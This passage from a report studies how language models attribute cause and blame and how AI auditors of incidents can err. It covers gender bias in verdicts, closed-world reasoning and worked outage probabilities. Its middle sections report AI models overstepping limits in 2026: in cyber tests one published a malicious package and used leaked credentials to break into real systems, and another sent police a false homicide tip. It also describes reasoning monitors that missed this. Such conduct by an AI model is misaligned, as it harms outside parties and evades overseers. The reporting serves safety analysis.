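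This is reasonable evidence that deliberate action and duty influence the judgements of small models. It does not show that the models follow the steps of any theory in order, and the researchers do not assume that they do. Duty may also have been easy for the probes to detect, because the vignettes fixed each person's duty by their role, such as supervisor or parent. Since the vignettes made clear what had caused the harm, the study could not measure how often a mistake about cause leads to a mistake about blame.

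The wording of the question can also affect models' answers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, on stories about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. Models and people gave almost the same average rating of this patient's responsibility for the behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But models were much less willing than people to call the patient "at fault" for not getting the kidney. Changing "responsible" to "at fault" made no comparable difference to people's answers.

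Most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually preferred to choose at random. This is a disagreement about values, and many doctors would side with the models. Auditors should decide in advance whether they are asking who caused the incident, who was responsible or who was at fault, because a model's answers to these questions may differ in ways its readers don't expect.

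### Verdicts that change with gender

*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used 11,270 conflicts from the same Reddit forum to test whether models judge men and women by the same standard. Each post described a conflict between its writer and one other person. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the two people's genders. Four models then judged whether the writer was at fault.

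In the table, the net shift is the share of comparisons in which the verdict changed in a woman's favour minus the share in which it changed against her.

| | Verdicts that changed | Net shift in women's favour | Odds of blame if the writer is a woman | Odds of blame if the other person is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | 2.4 points | 52% lower | 8.1 times as high |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 4.8 points | 35% lower | 9.2 times as high |
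| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 6.3% | 1.7 points | 26% lower | 3.5 times as high |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 5.2 points | 9% lower | 2.7 times as high |

The models judged women's conduct more leniently than men's, but they judged conduct much more harshly when it affected a woman. In one example, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because of the rent and the student debt. All four models excused him when his partner was a man, but three blamed him when his partner was a woman.

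The effect looks larger when measured in odds than in net shifts. The researchers used only posts on which at least 70 per cent of Reddit users had agreed, so most of the conflicts had a clear answer, and even a ninefold change in the odds will not overturn a very confident verdict. Some verdict changes were probably random, since the models did not always repeat their verdicts on an unchanged post.

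Changing one partner's gender also changes whether a couple is same-sex, which might itself affect the verdict. Sharma and colleagues looked separately at the 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romance. In all four models, the odds of blame were still about two to four times as high when the other person was a woman. Leniency towards women writers remained statistically significant in three of the models.

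This error is about which facts are relevant. In a collider problem, the second cause is relevant to the first, and the difficulty is knowing how far to adjust. Here the writer did the same thing for the same reasons in every version, so gender should normally make no difference, though it might in a few conflicts, such as one in which somebody felt physically threatened. A model could explain away perfectly and never link independent causes, yet still judge the same conduct differently depending on gender.

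The models' ratings hint at how the bias might work. The models rated a woman as more harmed and more reasonable than a man in the same position, and as 0.34 to 0.55 points less responsible for the conflict on a ten-point scale. The ratings don't prove that these impressions caused the verdicts, but if they did, the models would be adding facts that the story doesn't contain.

Errors of relevance are easier to test for than errors in explaining away, because the tester can know the right answer without base rates or causal strengths. An organisation could swap only the names of two vendors or two AI agents in an incident record and check whether its auditor model's verdict on the same conduct changes.

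### Whether the rule-breaker counts as the cause

People mix questions of cause and blame more than the three psychological models suggest. When an outcome required two actions, they tend to say that the one that broke a rule caused it. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who is not allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. Most people say that Billy caused it to break, though it would not have broken without Suzy either.

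Nie and colleagues collected 144 stories from psychology papers and asked 25 people about each. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was unusual or broke a rule. Among the models of the time, the smallest showed no such preference, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had a stronger one than people. People also give more weight to broken rules than to merely unusual events. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model did the same, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT leaned the other way.

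Later tests suggest that models of early 2025 still did not reliably single out rule-breakers as causes. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered only 45 per cent of causal-judgement questions correctly, partly because it ignored norms. Where people named only the person who had broken a rule as a cause, it tended to name the person who had followed the rule as well.

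*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger successor with 1,093 stories. Seven ordinary models scored between 59 and 65 per cent. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, scored 57 and 55 per cent, barely better than the 54 per cent a model would get by always answering yes. The task is also hard for people, as four people averaged 66 per cent on 100 of the stories. An answer counts as correct if it matches the majority's judgement, even when the majority was narrow.

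Scores rose to between 65 and 72 per cent when the researchers had the models identify features such as broken rules and intentions, then apply a fixed set of rules to reach a verdict. But the researchers had also used the same fixed rules to check the answers to the 930 stories GPT-4o generated for the benchmark, so the method had an advantage on those stories that it would not have on new ones.

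These scores also mix norms with other influences. In one story, Janet forgets to oil a machine, which is her job. Kate, who works in human resources, notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks. The benchmark counts Kate's inaction as a cause, although she broke no rule, because she knowingly let the machine break. Of these three tests, only MoCa estimated the effect of norms separately, and the models it tested are more than three years old. It is an open question whether the leading models of late 2026 tend to pick the rule-breaker as the cause.

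It is debatable whether an auditor model should name only the person who broke a rule as the cause. Breaking a rule doesn't make an action contribute more to the outcome, so Gemini was right, in one sense, to name both people. But people who ask for the cause of an accident often want to know what should have gone differently, and the broken rule is usually a good answer. A report can serve both purposes if it lists everything that was necessary for the failure and then states separately which actions broke a rule. If it names only the rule-breaker, readers may overlook a badly designed system in which one broken rule was enough to cause an outage.

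### Blame for joint failures

No published study seems to have measured explaining away in language models' judgements of blame. In the closest work, *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues asked ten models to assign blame or credit to pairs of contestants trying to lift a box. They told the models each contestant's strength and effort. Each contestant's force was strength multiplied by effort, and the pair succeeded if their combined force at least equalled the box's weight.

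People mostly judged contestants by how hard they had tried and by how easily each could have changed the result. Suppose the box weighs 5 and both contestants have a strength of 5, but one uses 20 per cent effort and the other 60. Their combined force is 4, so they fail. They would have succeeded if the first had raised their effort to 40 per cent, or the second to 80. If every higher level of effort was equally likely, the first had a 76 per cent chance of changing the result and the second a 53 per cent chance. In the formula that best fits people's answers, a contestant gets less blame when the partner could easily have made the lift succeed.

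Most of the models judged by force alone. When a weak contestant made a full effort and a strong one made little, but both exerted the same force, people blamed the strong one more, while the models blamed the two about equally. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, a companion paper on three of the models, reports correlations with people's answers of 0.79 to 0.90 for credit. For blame, the correlations were −0.11 for GPT-4o mini, 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for GPT-4. An auditor model that judged this way would blame an overloaded component as much as an underused one that had done the same amount of work. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, though, and the larger ones' judgments were generally closer to people's.

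The task resembles explaining away because one party's blame can fall when another party could have prevented the failure. But both contributions were certain, so the models never had to revise a belief about whether something had happened. The test with two independent faults, suggested earlier for root cause analysis, could measure explaining away in judgments of blame if researchers asked separately how likely it was that the engineer had made a bad change, whether the failure would have happened without it, and how much blame the engineer deserved. If they asked only about blame, they could not tell whether it fell because the engineer seemed less likely to have made the mistake or because the mistake seemed to matter less.

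An auditor model might also have taken part in the work it reviews. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), 800 agents running Llama-3.3-70B played a game in pairs. Bolder choices earned more but risked an attack by a predator. The agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 for people. After a failure, both people and agents accepted more blame if they had been bolder than their partner, but the effect was weaker in agents. The self-serving bias was small in this model, but an organisation would still do better to have a different system review the work.

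### How people divide causality between AI systems, users and developers

A person who reviews an auditor model's verdict brings their own tendencies to it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments in which British and American adults read about money stolen by hacking bank accounts. The participants rated how far each party had caused the loss, on a separate scale from 0 to 100 for each. These are average ratings from the second and third experiments:

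| What happened | AI system | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to hack the accounts, and it did | 62 | 82 |
| The human asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 80 | 51 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 |
| The AI told the human to hack the accounts, and the human did | 56 | 84 |
| The AI asked for money, and the human chose to hack | 27 | 93 |

When only the human or only the AI system had chosen the crime, people considered the one who chose it the main cause. When one ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, people rated the human as more of a cause, whether the human gave the order or followed it. Blame ratings followed the same pattern. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less free than a human to refuse an order.

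In the fourth experiment, the story also included the AI's developer, who had either ignored a warning from security tests or never run them. People rated the developer as a major cause in both cases. Adding the developer barely changed ratings of the AI but lowered ratings of the user, most clearly when the user had only asked for money. The drop in that case is surprising because the new version of the story also had the user leave the AI unsupervised, which should have raised the user's rating.

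People seem to have rated the user lower because they divided responsibility among the humans, although the separate scales did not require this. The developer and the user each contributed to the AI's action, which makes the structure a collider, but the lower rating is not a case of explaining away because the story left no doubt about what the user had done.

The fifth experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user only asked for money, the user's average rating fell to 25, from 51 when the story had described a single AI system, even though the user had done the same thing. An auditor model that lists each software component separately might lead readers to hold the user less responsible than one that reports on the system as a whole. Nobody has tested this with real incident reports, and all five experiments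 used variations of one short story.

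## How each error would change an incident verdict

A model can fail a laboratory task and still produce sound audits. For a laboratory error to mislead an investigation, four things must be true:

1. The auditor model also makes the error when it reads the records of an incident.
2. The incident has a causal structure in which the error changes the answer.
3. The error survives the format of the audit and reaches the verdict.
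4. Nobody corrects the verdict before acting on it.

Support for the first premise varies by error. Dettki and colleagues found the two classic human errors, weak explaining away and treating independent causes as linked, mainly in small or old models, so support for those is weak. Support is stronger for the closed-world reading, which most of their models showed, though only on short prompts. The preference for rules in which one cause is enough had almost disappeared from the best models of 2025. The most direct support is for clinging to an early explanation, which Riddell and colleagues observed in models diagnosing software faults.

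The evidence for the second premise consists of individual incidents, with no overall frequency. Explaining away matters only when an investigator has confirmed one possible cause and remains unsure about another. Engineers can often settle that doubt by inspecting the other possible cause directly instead of relying on inference. Riddell and colleagues' test cases cannot be used to estimate a frequency because each had exactly one fault.

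The third premise often fails. Suppose the investigator has confirmed that the certificate expired, and one auditor then gives a bad configuration change a probability of 0.34 while another gives it 0.54. Both will name the certificate if the form asks for a single cause. The difference matters if the form asks for every likely contributor, or if somebody uses the figures to decide what to check next.

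A format can also introduce an error. The software that condensed the records for Riddell and colleagues' test flagged a measurement only if it was more than three standard deviations from its average, and kept only the first occurrence of a frequent log message. A fault that slowly used up memory without crossing that threshold would not have appeared among the alerts, and a model that treated the alerts as complete would have attributed the incident to another cause.

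A human reviewer may not notice that an auditor has explained away too little, because people tend to make the same error. People leave more room for unlisted causes than most models do, so they should be better at catching a verdict that assumes the listed causes are the only ones.

### The outage with each error

In the outage example, each fault has a base rate of 0.3 and a strength of 0.8, and the leak is 0.1. The table compares the correct probability of a bad configuration change with the answer an auditor would give if it made one error.

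| What is true of the outage | Correct | The auditor's error | Auditor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate expired | 0.34 | Does not explain away | 0.54 |
| Certificate expired | 0.34 | Associative bias: raises the prior to 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Certificate expired | 0.34 | Treats the faults as mutually exclusive | 0 |
| Certificate valid | 0.78 | Closed-world reading | 1.00 |
| Certificate valid, true leak 0.3 | 0.55 | Closed-world reading | 1.00 |
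| Certificate expired, outage needs both faults | 0.89 | Assumes either fault is enough | 0.34 |
| Certificate valid, outage needs both faults | 0.30 | Assumes either fault is enough | 0.78 |

The auditor with the associative bias starts from the wrong prior but does the arithmetic correctly. Because the certificate has expired, it sets the probability of a bad change at 0.40 before considering the outage. Its probability after considering the outage is 0.40 × 0.964 / (0.40 × 0.964 + 0.60 × 0.82), or 0.44. If the team investigates anything above 0.5, this auditor causes no extra work, but the one that fails to explain away causes an extra investigation that takes some engineers' time.

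Treating the faults as mutually exclusive is riskier, because the auditor then drops a suspect that still has a one-in-three chance of being bad.

The closed-world reading is most harmful when the certificate turns out to be valid, because it then makes a bad configuration change look certain. If unlisted causes are common enough to give a leak of 0.3, the correct probability of a bad change is 0.55. Even that overstates the case for a rollback, because there is only a 0.36 chance that the change was bad and that undoing it would have prevented the outage. In nearly two cases out of three, a team that rolled back the change and closed the incident would have overlooked an unlisted cause that was enough by itself to produce the outage.

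Suppose the team then inspects the change and finds nothing wrong with it. A closed-world auditor has no explanation left and would have to conclude that one of the two checks was mistaken. An auditor that allows for a leak would look for a third fault.

### When both faults are necessary

The last two rows of the table assume that an outage has a probability of 0.9 if both faults are present and 0.05 otherwise. The outage alone raises the probability of a bad change from 0.30 to 0.72. Finding the expired certificate raises it again, to 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05), or 0.89. An auditor that used the certificate to explain away the bad change would clear a real contributor and miss an effective repair. Assuming neither fault ever prevents an outage, undoing the change would have prevented about 94 per cent of the outages that occur with both faults present, compared with 15 per cent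 when either fault alone is enough to cause an outage.

Several incidents in 2026 had a similar structure. Anthropic disclosed four in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a simulated target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

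Anthropic's verdict changed over six weeks. On 30 July, it called the incidents it then knew of closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly described the internet as a simulation. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The September assessment describes those problems as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

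Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline, so the misconfiguration was a necessary cause. But the amount of harm depended on the model. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer Claude models did so in roughly 30 per cent. Finding the misconfiguration was therefore no reason to rule out the model as a cause.

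Anthropic says its mistake in the July verdict was relying on what Claude said it believed. The verdict does not show that an auditor model explained away too much. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article on the September assessment, still gave the older reading that the environment had misled the model by accident and the model had believed it.

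An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes it easier to separate the model's contribution from that of the evaluation's design. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and The Record quotes it as saying that its own "evaluation design choices" had to some degree enabled what happened. UK AISI ran the same challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs, which leaves one in the other 79. Because all the models faced the same challenge, its design cannot easily explain why Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21 per cent of its runs and the others in about 1 per cent, unless the institute set up the models differently in some other respect.

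Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) includes a smaller case, in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website, as one of four kinds of unintended action. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the details. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it told the police that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description.

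The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit using forms. The false tip would have been prevented if the instructions had banned forms, or if the model had not invented a sighting. An auditor that stopped after finding the gap in the instructions would recommend another rule and not address the model's behaviour.

### How models took part in the investigation

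The September assessment also describes how Anthropic used models to investigate. For the July report, an AI agent searched for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set in which Claude did have access. The missed set contained the fourth incident, and staff found it in August while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator that Anthropic had engaged to investigate independently. A closed-world reading of the July scan, which assumes there were no incidents beyond those it found, would have been wrong because the list of runs to examine was incomplete.

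Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is reassuring about the first-pass filter, but four incidents are a small test of its sensitivity. A scan that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and Anthropic already knew how to describe these four.

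Models also graded much of the evidence. Anthropic's researchers designed the graders and read the outputs the graders flagged, but could not check every judgement by hand. They trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict by the same amount in both conditions will distort each rate but should largely preserve the difference.

The most informative comparisons tested counterfactuals by editing a transcript and letting the model continue from there. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it stop. Adding such evidence just before it committed to the PyPI plan raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent.

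That result counts against the July explanation but does not rule it out. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model's beliefs about the target evidently mattered once it was certain enough of them. The edited transcripts also kept the model's earlier actions, which may have encouraged it to continue.

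### When two auditors agree

An organisation might ask a second model to confirm the first one's verdict. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is correct if both models could have been wrong for the same reason.

Suppose a configuration change has a 20 per cent probability of being the cause of an incident, which is odds of 1 to 4. An auditor blames the change, and such a report is four times as likely if the change is the cause as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 4). The report raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. A second report of the same quality, with independent errors, raises them to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If the second auditor only repeats the first, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

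Real auditors will usually fall between independence and complete copying. Suppose each blames the change in 80 per cent of cases where it is the cause and 20 per cent where it is not, but the second copies the first half the time. If both blame the change, the probability that it is the cause is 60 per cent. The second report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with 4 if it were independent, so copying half the time removes most of its value.

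Models can make the same mistake without reading each other's verdicts, because they may share training text or receive the same condensed set of alerts. Choosing models from different developers helps only if their assumptions differ. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-mini both strongly tend to treat the causes they are given as the only possible ones, so both would confidently blame the configuration change once someone had ruled out the certificate.

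An auditor can also rely on the audited system's own account. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitors accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Their approval in effect repeated the model's account, as Anthropic's July verdict had.

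One precaution is to show the second auditor the evidence without the first auditor's account of it. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of output from the incident on its own, they judged 79 per cent of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. This gap somewhat exaggerates the bias, because researchers asked the separate copies a direct question and those copies had not read a prompt saying there was no internet. The gap still suggests that much of the misreading came from context rather than an inability to recognise the evidence.

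Running the same auditor several times is a weaker check. Repetition averages out random variation, such as the auditor choosing different steps in different runs, which Canale and Soulis observed, but it doesn't remove an assumption the model makes every time.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a series of technology failures made many people suspect a shared cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported these for the Associated Press:

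| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Failure during a server upgrade, stemming from a "latent defect" in a network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Network malfunction |
| 16 November | United Airlines | System outage, with no further cause given |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug affecting internal hardware systems |
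| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Failure during routine maintenance |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the disruptions were linked or came from a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. But The Week ran an article on 18 November under the headline *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), which presupposes that AI played a role.

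The cluster is more surprising if such failures rarely reach the news. If they occur independently and average one a week, the chance that at least one calendar week in a year has seven or more is about 1 in 230, and a shared cause deserves serious attention. If they average three a week, the chance is 83 per cent. These rates are invented, and the true one is hard to establish because editors probably pay more attention to a hotel chain's sign-in problem when flights have already stopped that week.

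An associative bias would make an investigator treat each failure as evidence for the next without checking how often failures normally occur. Grantham-Philips and colleagues do describe a plausible link, in which AI tools discover security flaws, organisations hurry to install patches, and the patches cause failures. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said this had happened at the National Security Agency after October's alert about flaws in the programming language PHP. That alert cannot be why Microsoft began deploying its network fix, because the deployment began in the summer. Microsoft did not say what the fix was for.

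The separate explanations don't entirely exclude a shared cause either. An expired certificate can explain away a bad configuration change because the two are competing explanations, but a faulty update doesn't compete with a rush to patch if the rush produced it. An auditor that treated every confirmed local fault as evidence against a common origin would then be explaining away a cause with its own effect. To test for a common origin, investigators would need to know why each organisation made its change and whether similar organisations that made no such change stayed online.

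Microsoft's explanation also has two parts: a defect in the network fix and an upgrade that exposed it. The defect was present for months before the upgrade failed, so it was apparently not enough to cause the failure by itself. An auditor that expects one sufficient cause might blame the upgrade, which happened last, and overlook the defect. Or it might find the defect and see no need to ask why the upgrade exposed it.

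### Making room for unlisted causes

The simplest remedy for a closed-world reading is to require the auditor to give a probability for "something not on this list". An auditor that always answers zero would then be easy to spot. In the outage with a valid certificate, the probability that neither listed fault was present is 22 per cent in the base case and 45 per cent if the leak is 0.3.

An organisation could check that answer against its own history. With the base figures, about 10 per cent of outages happen when neither listed fault is present, and with the higher leak about 25 per cent do. If a quarter of past outages had causes that nobody had listed at first, an auditor should expect a similar share among new ones. To estimate the leak, the organisation would also need records of days without outages, because an archive of outages doesn't show how often the service stays up when neither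 fault is present.

Dettki and colleagues didn't test an instruction of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from games. GX-Chen and colleagues improved GPT-4o's exploration by making it write down many hypotheses, and Jhaveri and colleagues helped reasoning models by telling them to think in opposites. Neither experiment tested whether a model would assign a sensible probability to causes it couldn't name.

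The position of the instruction may matter. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript that only named systems were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 per cent after one further turn of its own activity, and in 40 per cent after three. If auditors behave similarly, a request to consider other causes should go just before the verdict rather than at the top of a long prompt. But an auditor reading logs might not become as committed to its course as a model carrying out an attack.

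A related method is to have the auditor review its own draft as if someone else had written it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp summarise an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and co-authors, who took wrong claims from mathematical and logical reasoning and changed only their apparent source. Models explicitly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was no longer presented as their own thought. The experiment tested error-spotting on problems with definite answers, and questions about causes seldom have answers that definite.

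### Separating the diagram from the arithmetic

A model can also supply the causal diagram and its numbers while an ordinary program calculates the answer. For the outage, the auditor would list the two faults, draw their arrows and estimate the base rates, strengths and leak. The calculation could then no longer cause a failure to explain away.

This would help inconsistent models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite most and would change little for consistent ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. With either, the program would reproduce any error in the diagram. If the diagram sets the leak to zero, the program treats a bad configuration change as certain once the certificate proves valid. If the diagram has the two causes acting independently, the program lowers the probability of a bad change even when the incident required both faults.

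Its main advantage may be that people can dispute the assumptions one at a time. The team could rerun the calculation with a leak of 0.3, or with a rule that requires both faults, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the team would next need to find out which assumption is right, for example by testing the bad configuration with a valid certificate.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy for the blicket game divided the work in a similar way. But their code only had to check whether each hypothesis was possible, while in an incident someone usually has to estimate how likely each one is.

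A team can test whether an auditor's figures are consistent without a full diagram or knowing what caused the outage. The probability before the certificate check must equal the average of the two possible probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example, the certificate is 54 per cent likely to be expired given the outage, and 0.54 × 0.34 + 0.46 × 0.78 gives the original 0.54. If an auditor would stay at 0.54 for an expired certificate and rise to 0.78 for a valid one, the weighted average is 0.65, so at least one of its answers is wrong.

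Dettki and colleagues mention that Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used such identities to study whether models' probability judgements are coherent. Testing the identities cannot detect a closed-world reading, because its probabilities are consistent: 0.59 before the check, and 0.30 or 1.00 after it.

### Pairing people with models

Dettki and colleagues suggest that models could compensate for human biases. They did not test this, but averaging a person's answer with a model's shows how it could work. Suppose a person ignores the certificate check and always answers 0.54, while a closed-world model answers 0.30 if the certificate has expired and 1.00 if it is valid. Their answers average 0.42 for an expired certificate and 0.77 for a valid one, and the correct answers are 0.34 and 0.78. The average is closer to correct than the person's answer in both cases, and much closer than the model's when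 the certificate is valid.

The benefit disappears if both partners make the same mistake. Both adults and models have more trouble with rules that require two causes together. If the outage needed both faults, the correct answers would be 0.89 and 0.30, and the same average of 0.42 and 0.77 would be badly wrong each time. Someone would have to ask explicitly whether either fault alone could have brought the service down.

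Reviewers could write down their own list of causes and rough probabilities before opening the model's report. A person who reads the model's verdict first may repeat it, and their agreement would add as little evidence as that of the second auditor who copied the first. Where the two assessments differ, reviewers should look for the assumption behind the difference before averaging the probabilities. If the model's report expresses certainty about the configuration change and the engineer is unsure, the engineer may know of a third way for the service to fail.
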